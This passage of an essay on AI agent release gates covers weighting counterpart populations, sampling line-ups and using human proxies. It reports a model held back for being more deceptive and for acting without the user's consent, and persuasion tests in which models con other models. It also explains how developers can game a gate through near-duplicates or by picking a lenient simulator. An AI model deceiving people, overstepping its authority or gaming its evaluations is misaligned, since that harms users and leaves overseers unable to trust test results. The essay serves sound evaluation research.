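| Equal, with three near-duplicates of own copies added | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Equal, with three near-duplicates of the older model added | 14% | 14% | 57% | 14% | 3.4% |
| Today's expected shares | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 3.1% |
| Later expected shares | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 7.2% |

### Equal weights and duplicates

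Equal weights require no market data. Under equal weights, the candidate's harm rates of 12%, 3%, 2% and 1% with the four ordinary types average 4.5%, so it passes.

But this average depends on how many entries of each type the developer lists, even if the extra entries are near-duplicates that add no new information about the candidate. Suppose the developer adds three versions of the candidate with slightly reworded instructions, and each brings out harm in 12% of encounters, as the original does. The score becomes (4 × 12 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 7 = 7.7%, and the candidate fails. Adding three near-duplicates of the older model instead would lower the score to 3.4%. If the developer adds both sets, the score is exactly 6.0% and the candidate just passes.

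This can happen without intent to cheat. If the population includes every available version, a vendor that publishes a minor update every month will gradually fill it. But a developer that wants to pass can also add counterparts deliberately to get this effect, and each addition will look like thoroughness.

An obvious remedy is to sort the counterparts into families, give each family the same weight and divide that weight among its members. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) give a more general version for benchmark tasks in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. The evaluator chooses a measure of distance between items, and only items that are close together share weight. Every item keeps some weight, and a slight change to an item changes the weights only slightly. In the invented example, the four near-identical versions of the candidate would together count about as much as one, and the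 score would return to roughly 4.5%.

The evaluator still has to choose how to measure the distance between counterparts. Version numbers are a poor guide, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were consecutive releases that behaved quite differently in business simulations. The candidate's harm rates are no better, because they would make older models (2%) and people (1%) look almost identical. It makes more sense to compare how the counterparts act in a fixed set of situations, and to group them before anyone sees the candidate's results.

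### Expected shares

Weighting by expected share estimates how often the candidate will do harm in use, which is what a release gate is usually meant to measure. It also keeps duplicates from distorting the score, provided that the developer divides a type's share among its versions. Four near-identical versions of the candidate would split the same 10% of encounters, and today's score would stay at 3.1%.

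The shares are hard to measure. A developer can count encounters on its own platform, but it sees only one side of most exchanges, and an agent on the other side may not reveal which model it runs on. The developer can therefore often estimate only a range. If it believes that the candidate's own copies make up between 5% and 20% of today's encounters, and the other types keep their proportions to one another, the score lies between 2.6% and 4.1%. The candidate passes throughout that range, so the developer doesn't need a better estimate for today's decision. It would need one if the copies' share could be as high as 39%, where the verdict changes. The mix will also change after the release, which is a separate problem.

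The developer also has to choose the unit for the shares. If it counts encounters, a negotiation over a factory gets the same weight as a question about opening hours. It could instead weight encounters by the money or the number of people affected, but then the score would no longer be the percentage of encounters in which harm occurs, and the developer would have to set a new limit.

Weighting counterparts by their share of encounters can hide a serious problem with a rare type. A type with 1% of encounters adds at most one percentage point to the average harm rate, even if the candidate harms it every time. The developer should therefore publish the harm rate for each type next to the average. Others can then apply their own weights, and a customer whose agents deal mostly with people can look at the harm rate for people alone.

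### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging, which calculates the weights from the results so that nobody has to decide which agents are duplicates. Their worked example has three agents that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the row agent's log-odds of winning, the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. A value of 4.6 means a chance of about 99%, zero means an even match, and −4.6 means about 1%.

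| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 |

Each agent averages zero, which is right, because none is better than the others. If we add an exact copy of C, A loses to both copies and its average falls to −1.15, while B beats both copies and its average rises to 1.15. B now looks like the best agent, although its play hasn't changed.

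Nash averaging replaces the plain average in four steps:

1. Imagine two players who each choose a mix of agents. A player's payoff is the expected log-odds that an agent from its mix beats one from the other player's mix.
2. Find a mix that no other mix can beat on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. With three agents, the only such mix is one third each, since a player who leaned towards A would lose to one who leaned towards C.
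3. If several mixes qualify, take the most even one, meaning the one with the greatest entropy.
4. Score each agent by its average result against that mix.

With the copy of C included, A and B still need one third each, and the two Cs need one third between them. Any split between the Cs works because their results are identical. Step 3 gives each C one sixth. A's score is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, and the others also score zero, as they did before the copy was added.

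The method can change conclusions on real data. Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with one player choosing agents and the other choosing the games on which those agents did worst. With this method, humans tied with the best programs. The researchers suggest that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

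### Later rating methods

Nash averaging works only for two players with strictly opposed interests, but in most encounters between AI agents both sides can gain from a deal or lose from a fight. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) drops that restriction. It models a population for each role in a game, with every member using the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to a different agent, and the others tend to copy the switch if the new agent does well. An agent's rank depends on how much time the populations spend using it in the long run. This method handles circles of agents in which each beats the next, more than two players, and games with different roles. The calculation also stays feasible where finding a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable.

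*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem of duplicates in leaderboards that use Elo ratings, the chess system for turning wins and losses into a single number. In the paper's simulation, developers kept adding whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating on a set of prompts. The models grew stronger in the skills that the prompts over-represented and neglected the rest. Similarly, a developer that trains its candidate until it passes a gate could end up with a model that behaves well towards the most duplicated counterparts but improves less with others. Liu and colleagues avoid this effect by choosing equilibria with a measure of evenness that adjusts for similarity between options.

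In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first rating that ignores duplicates with any number of players and any combination of interests. They look for joint plans that no player wants to abandon, choose the most stable one, and rate each option by how much a player would lose by switching to it. By varying the population in a rock-paper-scissors game, they could make a plain average favour any of the three moves, while their method always rated the moves equally. On a benchmark with 18 kinds of task, their method tied four language models for first place because each had its own strengths. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lets the result vary with the setting, so that one model can lead in mathematics and another elsewhere.

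### Why ranking weights do not suit a gate

These methods identify strong players, whereas the purpose of a release gate is to estimate how much harm the candidate will do. A counterpart can be unimportant in a contest and still be someone the candidate should not harm.

In the invented example, suppose one imaginary player chooses between the candidate and its predecessor to keep harm low, while the other chooses among the four ordinary counterpart types to make harm high. Balduzzi and colleagues used this version of Nash averaging for Atari. The second player puts half its weight on own copies, half on rivals' models and none on older models or people. The candidate scores 7.5% and fails. Its score would not change if its harm rate with people rose from 1% to 4%.

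The weights also depend on the predecessor's results, and they are unstable. The predecessor's harm rate with rivals' models is 5%. If the developer had measured 4.9%, all the weight would move to own copies and the candidate would score 12%. If it had measured 5.1%, own copies would get only 23% of the weight and the candidate would pass with 5.1%. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in another model's results, far less than ordinary sampling error, would decide whether the candidate is released. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibrium weights can jump in this way. Their protection against duplicates covers only exact copies, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer call such guarantees "very brittle" once copies differ slightly.

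*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two related objections to Nash averaging over tasks: it may assess agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and it doesn't let the evaluator give important tasks more weight. The second objection is decisive for a release gate. Listing the same counterpart twice in a test adds no information, but if twice as many copies of a model are in use, the candidate meets it more often. A method that treats both as redundancy removes the difference in frequency that made the candidate fail with the later mix.

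The best argument for game-theoretic weights is that nobody can tune them to make a model pass. A developer gets most of this protection by publishing its counterpart families and their shares before the test. Nash averaging could still be useful as a diagnostic because it identifies the counterparts that separate one model from another. A developer could then run more tests with those counterparts.

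### The Diplomacy population test

Researchers working on the board game Diplomacy had to choose a population for much the same reasons. Seven players compete for control of Europe and can hardly win without helping one another. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested new programs for this version in games with a fixed set of eight baseline programs.

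They added one newcomer to the eight and filled each of the seven seats at random from the resulting nine, allowing repeats. They kept only the games in which the newcomer had at least one seat, and they tested each newcomer separately, using 1,000 games per test. An earlier study had put all the newcomers into one population, so each one's score partly depended on which others were being tested. In a release gate, separate tests keep a candidate's result from depending on which other models the company is working on.

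Because seating is random, the newcomer meets at least one copy of itself in about 32% of the games that count, so the test covers this case without a separate arrangement. But the design doesn't deal with near-duplicates. Four of the eight baselines are versions of one type of program, so that type fills half of the baselines' seats on average, and a newcomer that suits it gains an advantage. The researchers wanted a range of human-like opponents and may have been content with this.

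Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons against relying on head-to-head matches between a new program and an older one. Some programs specialise in exploiting one kind of opponent and do less well against others. Programs that learned by playing themselves can also settle on different conventions, so either of two equally well-trained programs may look very weak in a group made up of copies of the other. DORA, a program that learned without human games, did very well with copies of itself but scored only 13% in the mixed population, slightly below the 14.3% that seven equal players would average. The two new programs scored 28% and 29%.

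A later tournament gives some evidence that the population test measured real differences in playing strength. Four of the programs took part, with one program and six people in each game. The two new programs again came first among the four, with average scores of 27% and 26%, followed by a specialised exploiter with 23% and DORA with 13%. This ranking matches the population test except for the order of the two new programs, which were too close to separate. However, each program played 50 games, so the standard errors were three to four percentage points. As in Melting Pot, the scores measure a program's success, not the harm it does to others.

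### Line-ups and runs

Even the Diplomacy researchers tried only some of the possible groups. With nine programs and six other seats, a newcomer can face 3,003 different line-ups, three times the number of games in each test. The general formula for k types of counterpart in m other seats, ignoring who sits where, is

number of line-ups = (k + m − 1)! / (m! (k − 1)!)

Six types of counterpart in four other seats give 126 line-ups. At 1,000 runs each, that is 126,000 runs, which a large company might be able to afford if the encounters are short. Thirty counterparts in the same four seats give 40,920 line-ups and almost 41 million runs. If the seats have different roles, such as buyer and seller, the numbers are even larger.

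A developer can estimate the average over all line-ups from a sample of them, but the estimate will have sampling error. The table shows this error for a true harm rate of 3%, assuming the runs are independent.

| Runs | Standard error | Measured rate in about 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 points | 0% to 6% |
| 400 | 0.9 points | 1.3% to 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.3 points | 2.5% to 3.5% |
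| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 2.7% to 3.3% |

Halving the error in an estimated failure rate takes four times as many runs. A hundred runs are too few to reliably distinguish a candidate that fails 3% of the time from one near the 6% limit, but a thousand are usually enough. Very rare failures need a different calculation.

The weights also affect the standard error. If the developer runs 250 two-agent encounters with each of the four ordinary types, the standard error is about 0.5 points for today's mix but 1.1 points for the later one, because half of the later score depends on the 250 encounters with own copies. The later score of 7.2% would be only about one standard error above the limit. Giving own copies 700 of the 1,000 encounters reduces the later score's standard error to about 0.75 points.

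### Sampling the line-ups

The simplest method is to fill each seat at random according to the expected shares and run each resulting line-up once. Setting up a few line-ups and running each many times takes less work, but the estimated rate of harm can be far off. Suppose that one line-up in ten leads to harm in 30% of runs and the rest never do, so that the true rate is again 3%. A developer that draws ten line-ups and runs each 100 times has a 35% chance of drawing only harmless ones, in which case it would report no harm in 1,000 runs. With 1,000 separately drawn line-ups, each run once, the standard error is the 0.5 points in the table.

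Purely random seating still misses line-ups that are rare today but common later. With four other seats, copies of the tested agent fill all of them in one run in 10,000 if they make up 10% of counterparts, but in one run in 16 if they make up 50%. The developer can solve this by doing a few hundred runs with each number of copies, from zero to four, and weighting each group's harm rate by how often that group would occur. The same runs give a score for today's mix and for the later one, and the runs with four copies also serve as the universalization test from Melting Pot.

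Developers can also use the results so far to decide what to run next. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle do this for Game Arena, where language models play ten games. The scheduler starts with a target number of matches for each pair of models. It lowers the target once confidence about which model is stronger exceeds 95%, and can raise it again if confidence falls. In the eight games without teams, this reduced the number of matches by 61.9%.

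A gate could use the same idea and spend its remaining runs on the counterparts that contribute most to the uncertainty in the score. But the Game Arena scheduler only has to establish which agent is better, whereas a gate with an absolute threshold has to measure the score itself. A developer that checks the score after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below 6% will pass too many unsafe candidates, so the developer has to fix the stopping rule beforehand and allow for the repeated checks.

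*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson et al., 2026) compares several methods of choosing the next test. Elo ratings reliably reduced ranking errors despite their known theoretical flaws. When individual tasks ranked the agents very differently from the overall ranking, choosing tasks to represent the different rankings proportionally helped. This gives some indirect support for spreading runs over counterparts that bring out different behaviour.

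### How many counterparts are enough

Recent benchmarks for language-model agents give little guidance on how to weight and sample counterparts. *PillagerBench* (2025), which has teams of agents compete in Minecraft, uses five built-in opponents per scenario and typically plays five episodes against each. That may be enough to compare average points, but if a release gate used the same 25 runs, a candidate with a true harm rate of 3% would show no harm 47% of the time. *VS-Bench* (2025) tests models with copies of themselves and with conventional game-playing agents, and acknowledges that a population of diverse opponents would give a fuller picture. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) leaves out extensive tests of how the choice of partners affects its results, citing limited computing power and money.

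A developer can get a partial answer from its own data by leaving out one type at a time and recalculating the score. With equal weights in the invented example, leaving out rivals' models, older models or people raises the score from 4.5% to between 5.0% and 5.7%. Leaving out copies of the model being tested lowers it to 2.0%. These copies therefore account for more than half of the score, and the developer would learn more by adding varied versions of them than by adding a tenth older model. It should count those versions as one family in the score.

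## What can stand in for people

In the invented example, the candidate has a harm rate of 1% with people. To measure such a rate before release, a developer needs someone or something to play the customer or the colleague. The developer can recruit people, train a model to imitate recorded human behaviour, tell a language model to act as a person, or write a script. Only the last three are human proxies, but recruited people are stand-ins too, because a paid participant who pretends to return a pair of shoes loses nothing if the refund fails.

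| Stand-in | Main cost | What it can reproduce | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited people | Pay, preparation time, ethical review | Real confusion, learning and stubbornness | They act a part for small stakes, and those most at risk may be missing |
| Imitation models | Recordings of people doing the same task | Typical moves in familiar situations | They get stuck in unfamiliar situations and don't learn |
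| Language models acting as people | Computing | Long conversations on almost any topic | They are too polite, patient and forthcoming |
| Scripted users | Writing time | Exactly the same words or rule every time | They can't react to anything the writer didn't foresee |

### The cooking game

An early example of testing with proxies before people used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, fill a pot with three ingredients, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both get the same reward, so they do best if they divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

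In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues suspected that agents trained with copies of themselves would make bad partners for people. An opponent's mistake helps the agent in a competitive game, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players, and an agent trained only with copies of itself won't have learned to account for it.

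The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They used one half to train a model to choose the action a person would have chosen (behaviour cloning), then trained an agent to cooperate with that model. They used the other half to train a second imitation model as the test partner. As in Melting Pot, the agent never trained with its test partner, so it could not simply learn that partner's quirks.

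The self-trained agents scored very well with their own copies and far worse with the proxy. The agent trained with the imitation model did much better. Carroll and colleagues then replaced the proxy with 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation model beat the self-trained ones in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Testing with the proxy had given the right direction for the result but overestimated its size.

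One likely reason is that people learn. Some self-trained agents kept to a fixed route even when a person was standing in the way, and people worked out where not to stand. The proxy could not learn this and sometimes repeated the same useless action until the researchers added a rule that made it move at random. The proxy's failure to adapt made the self-trained agents look worse than they were with people. In a test of harm, the same failure could make a dishonest agent look safer than it would be with people, since a proxy that never learns never comes to trust it.

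Some participants spent their games getting in the agent's way, apparently to see what would break it. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games because of such behaviour or faulty recordings. When they included these games, the lead over one of the two self-trained types fell just short of statistical significance. Removing uncooperative players makes sense in a study of teamwork, but a developer testing for harm should keep them, because some customers will behave the same way.

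In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used proxies to decide which agents were worth testing with people. They trained their new agent with 32 self-trained partners, each saved at three stages (untrained, half-trained and fully trained), to expose it to different habits and levels of skill. They then tested it and its rivals with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: an imitation model, a varied set of self-trained agents, and untrained agents.

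The new agent came first with all three proxies and with 114 people, who played 20 one-minute games each and preferred it to every alternative. Tests with the proxies had shown that the early stages were essential, because without them the agent's deliveries with the imitation model fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. The games with people confirmed this. Scores did not fully reflect participants' preferences, however. Two of the weaker agents delivered similar numbers of soups with people, but participants clearly preferred the one trained with an imitation of human play.

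In both studies, proxies and people agreed on which agent was best, as they broadly did in the Diplomacy research. This is good evidence for using proxies to choose between agents, but weaker evidence for using them to judge agents against an absolute threshold.

Artificial partners can also all lack the same kind of human behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes in which a person wants to cook only tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method ignored this preference and spoiled the soup by adding onions. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the same score, so it had never practised with anyone who had other preferences.

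### What recruited people cost

Sessions in the study by Strouse and colleagues lasted 31 minutes on average, and participants earned about $10.74 each, mostly as a bonus for soups delivered. The total was roughly $1,200 for 2,280 games. At the same hourly rate, a thousand ten-minute conversations with a candidate would cost about $3,400, plus platform fees and staff time. Any company that trains a leading model can afford this, so the cost of paying participants is not a good reason to avoid testing with people.

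One reason to use stand-ins is that studies with people take time. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the company ran two persuasion tests with people on a near-final version of the model. It ran all its other tests, apart from outside attempts to break the model, on the final version. It judged that the earlier results still applied because the later changes were small. That may well have been right, but a developer that changes its candidate every few days can't repeat a study with people each time. Such a study also requires showing an unreleased product to hundreds of strangers.

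Ethics sets a firmer limit on testing with people. A developer can't let a candidate agent really defraud participants, or recruit people with dementia to find out whether the agent will exploit them. The developer can give participants imaginary money instead, but then has to guess how they would behave with their own.

### Language models as simulated users

Most developers who need many conversations use a language model to play the customer. Two studies from 2026 checked this practice by having people play the customer in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In each task, the customer has a goal, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and the agent has a database and company rules. A program checks whether the agent made the right changes.

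In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. Four models specially trained to simulate users or human behaviour made it look worse, which the researchers attribute to these models' trouble following their role instructions.

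The conversations show why the general-purpose models were easier customers. People sent messages of three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49%. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode at first, was later unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three.

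These habits could hide harm as well as failure. A candidate that acts too quickly on ambiguous requests might cancel the wrong order, but a simulated customer who explains everything clearly will seldom expose this flaw. Zhou and colleagues did not measure harm rates, so their 14-point gap doesn't estimate the error in a safety test, but it does show that the error can be large even in routine tasks.

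Sounding human is also a poor guide to whether a proxy predicts outcomes. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulators and with people. Of the 16 simulators in their main results, GPT-4o had the smallest gap, at 9.6 points, although its style was among the least human. Groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points on the same measure, so the best simulator was almost as close to people as one group of people was to another, at least in these tasks. A developer choosing a proxy for a gate should compare harm rates first and give less weight to style, such as punctuation and politeness.

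Better instructions may help, but they can also make results worse. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and get frustrated, it became less polite, as intended. But the average gap in outcomes on the 50 tasks they tried rose from 18 to 29 points.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across customer models, with overlapping results for some models in between. If a safety score varied as much, a developer could get its candidate through the test by choosing a customer model that produced a passing score.

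People in four countries then attempted 18 tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every time with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator but only 39.0% with the U.S. participants. The success rate with the simulator was too low for one group of tasks and too high for another, so subtracting a constant would not correct the error.

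Selection probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. The researchers sorted tasks by their results in five simulated runs each, and a task that failed all five partly through bad luck would have done better in another five, even with the same simulator. This explanation is weaker for the tasks in the middle, where luck could have either raised or lowered the results.

The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people but only 40% of those with the simulator. A developer that studied only simulated failures would spend too much effort on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it deal with confused customers.

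Simulated customers may also not be reliable judges of whether harm occurred. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators rated the quality of conversations more generously than people did. People also considered a third of the conversations that passed the automatic check to be failures or only partial successes. Developers should have people review a sample of conversations, including some in which their own check found no harm.

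### When a model plays the victim

OpenAI used language models as targets of persuasion in two early release tests. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who has $100 and instructions to spend it rationally. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword without revealing this aim. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes both games and runs them with many pairings of models.

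GPT-4o was the target when OpenAI tested o1, one of its first reasoning models, in MakeMeSay. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reports that o1 succeeded about 50% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and 40% after. In MakeMePay, the target paid about 25% of the time before the measures and 11% after. GPT-4o was also the target for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*. GPT-4.5 did far better than OpenAI's other available models by asking for modest donations.

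In these two tests, a conversation between language models could contribute to a decision to block a release. Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the first version of the Preparedness Framework, and the tests were part of the evidence for a model's rating, alongside tests with people. Under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safety measures was "medium" or below.

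OpenAI's best-known use of these proxies in a release gate ended in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in Version 2 of the framework. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The change does not show that the proxies had failed. Persuasion is not among the categories in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new version, or in the GPT-6.2 card.

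The results were useful for comparing versions of a model, since the drop from 25% to 11% came from changes to the con artist while the mark stayed the same. But the 11% is not an estimate of the share of people who would pay. Only a test with people can show whether GPT-4.5's requests for small sums exploited something particular to GPT-4o or would work just as well on people.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows what such a test could look like. It adapted MakeMePay by giving participants the imaginary $100 and having them talk with the con artist for up to ten rounds. The researchers warned participants to be cautious and told them that no real money would leave their accounts. Some people might give away imaginary money more freely than their own, while others might guard it better because of the warning, so even this test would not yield a reliable rate of real fraud.

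Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, repeated MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and seven other persuasion tests on 15 models. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the target wherever a test needed one, and did not have any model try to persuade itself. The eight reliable tests produced only weakly similar rankings of the models' persuasiveness, with an average rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Among the five most advanced models, the average was zero.

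Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and almost every conversation in MakeMePay, so it scored near the bottom on both, although it was one of the two best persuaders in four of the five tests of honest argument. It is reasonable for a release gate to count a refusal as harmless, because that reflects how the model behaves as deployed. But the developer should also report what happens when the candidate doesn't refuse, since some users will find ways around its refusals.

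Rankings were fairly similar when the target model changed. When Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of the other tests with a Claude model as the target, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. They did not make this check for MakeMePay or MakeMeSay, and swapping one language model for another does not show whether the rankings would hold with people as targets.

### How much error a gate can tolerate

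A proxy can support a threshold only if its error is too small to change the verdict. If the developer applies the limit to people alone, the error in their harm rate has to be smaller than the candidate's distance from the limit. When people are one row in a weighted score, their share of encounters reduces the effect of the error:

people's share × error in their harm rate < distance between score and limit

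With today's mix in the invented example, the score is 3.1%, the limit is 6% and people make up 20% of encounters. The score is 2.9 points below the limit, so the proxy can understate the harm rate with people by up to 2.9 / 0.20 = 14.5 points. The candidate would fail only if the true harm rate with people exceeded 15.5%, so even a poor proxy would probably be good enough.

With the later mix, the proxy doesn't affect whether the candidate passes. The candidate fails with a score of 7.2%, and it would still fail with 7.1% if it never harmed a person.

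The condition is harder to meet when more of the encounters are with people. Suppose the candidate is a customer-service agent that meets people 90% of the time and its own copies 10% of the time. It scores 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1%, and the tolerable error falls to 3.9 / 0.9, or about 4.3 points. If the developer sets a separate limit of 2% for harm to people, the proxy has to be accurate to within one point.

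| Case (invented figures) | Score | Limit | Tolerable error in the harm rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | 3.1% | 6% | 14.5 points |
| Later mix | 7.2% | 6% | Verdict doesn't depend on the proxy |
| Customer-service mix | 2.1% | 6% | 4.3 points |
| People alone | 1.0% | 2% | 1 point |

No published study shows that a simulated user can estimate a harm rate to within one point. The tau-bench studies measured success, not harm, and found gaps of around 10 points or more. An error a tenth that size would use up the whole margin in the last row.

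When a candidate passes, the only dangerous error is one that understates harm. A developer could therefore use a proxy known to be easier to harm than most people, and accept that some safe candidates will fail. But the developer needs evidence that the proxy overstates harm, and the tau-bench results suggest that the direction of the error can change from task to task.

To measure the error, the developer has to run the same candidate in the same situations with the proxy and with people, which takes more people than one might expect. If 150 conversations produce no harm, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 2%. But a candidate with a true rate of 1% will get through 150 conversations without harm only 22% of the time. With 1,000 conversations, the developer has about a four in five chance of showing that such a candidate's rate is below 2%.

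At that point the developer hardly needs the proxy for this candidate, because it already has the answer directly from conversations with people. The proxy is still useful for finding problems early, comparing successive versions and testing situations too dangerous for human participants. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks.

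Reusing a measured error for the next candidate is riskier. A new model may persuade the proxy in ways that don't work on people, or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the ranking of simulators changed little, but all their human data came from conversations with GPT-5.2. People will also change their behaviour as they get used to a released model, so even an accurate proxy goes out of date.

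### The people an average hides

The discussion so far treats people as one type of counterpart, but they differ in culture, skill and vulnerability. Tests with a proxy that resembles the average person might miss problems that affect those most at risk. The study by Seshadri and colleagues provides a partial test of this objection. They chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with the simulator averaged 50%, which makes it easy to see how far its success rate with each group of people differed from that baseline.

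| Participants | Agent's success with people | Simulator's overstatement | Average gap across difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 points | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 10.6 points | 20.3 points |
| The same, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 16.6 points | 20.5 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 18.9 points |
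| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 6.3 points | 17.6 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator's errors on easy and hard tasks almost cancelled out. A developer that checked the simulator only with these speakers would have found it nearly perfect on average, but it overstated the agent's success with older speakers of African American Vernacular English by 16.6 points. That group had only 22 participants, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference between the two dialects was statistically significant overall and larger among older participants. The differences between countries were not significant, so the study supports the objection strongly for dialect but only weakly for nationality.

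The partners' skill also matters. When Strouse and colleagues removed the early-training versions of their agent's partners, its soup deliveries fell by more than half with the imitation model and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. A test with only competent partners would have understated the problem. Competent people also differ in how they play. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people playing a version of the cooking game followed several conventions for sharing the kitchen.

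Less is known about vulnerability, because researchers seldom test manipulative agents on the people these agents could hurt most. In one test that Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated, models try to persuade two simulated people to eat less meat. The 15 models' rankings for the two people correlated at −0.30. With so few models, the true correlation could be zero, but there is no sign that a model's success with one person predicts its success with the other.

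Such differences barely affect the release score. Suppose the candidate harms 10.5% of a vulnerable group that makes up 5% of the people it meets, and 0.5% of everyone else. The average is still 1%. A proxy that resembles only the majority would give 0.5%, and today's score would fall from 3.1% to 3.0%. The candidate passes either way, and the score does not show that it harms people in one group at twenty-one times the rate of everyone else.

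Simulating the average person more realistically would not solve this. The developer needs separate rows for the groups it has reason to worry about, each with its own limit, and it should recruit participants from those groups where this is safe. Telling a language model to act as a member of a group is a weaker substitute. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated users to be less polite could reduce the error for some groups, but they also cite research in which descriptions of a person's background produced stereotypes.

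Scripts are often the best choice for testing dangers that would be unethical to test on people. A developer can write a customer who mentions having memory problems and agrees to everything, then see whether the candidate sells the same insurance policy twice. Few real customers talk like this, but that doesn't matter much because the result isn't included in the average. If the candidate exploits the scripted customer, the developer has found a serious fault with only an afternoon's writing. A clean result is weaker evidence, since a real person might ask a question or reveal a fear that the writer never thought of.

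## Relative thresholds

Under a relative threshold, the candidate passes if it does no more harm than some other system in the same test, or only slightly more:

candidate's score ≤ reference's score + margin

The reference can be a model, a person or no agent. It has to take the candidate's place in the test, with the same role, tools, instructions and counterparts. The margin can be zero, a fixed number of percentage points or a percentage of the reference's score. In the invented example, the predecessor scores 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 3.8% with today's mix, so the candidate's 3.1% passes even with a margin of zero.

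OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. ABC Color's *OpenAI no lanzará su nuevo modelo de IA por problemas de seguridad* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than the previous version in two areas. It was more deceptive, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. It is unclear how large a setback OpenAI would have accepted.

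Jain added that a model has to stay within its authority without losing all initiative. A relative test that counts only harm would miss a loss of initiative, because an agent that refuses every task will score better than any predecessor. The developer therefore needs to check that the new model and its predecessor did a similar amount of work.

### Four things to compare with

| In the candidate's seat | Question | Extra work |
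|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | Will things get worse for others when customers upgrade? | Running the old model again |
| Rival's model | Would customers do less harm with a competing product? | Access to the rival's model |
| Person | Does it do more harm than the worker it replaces? | Recruiting people for the seat |
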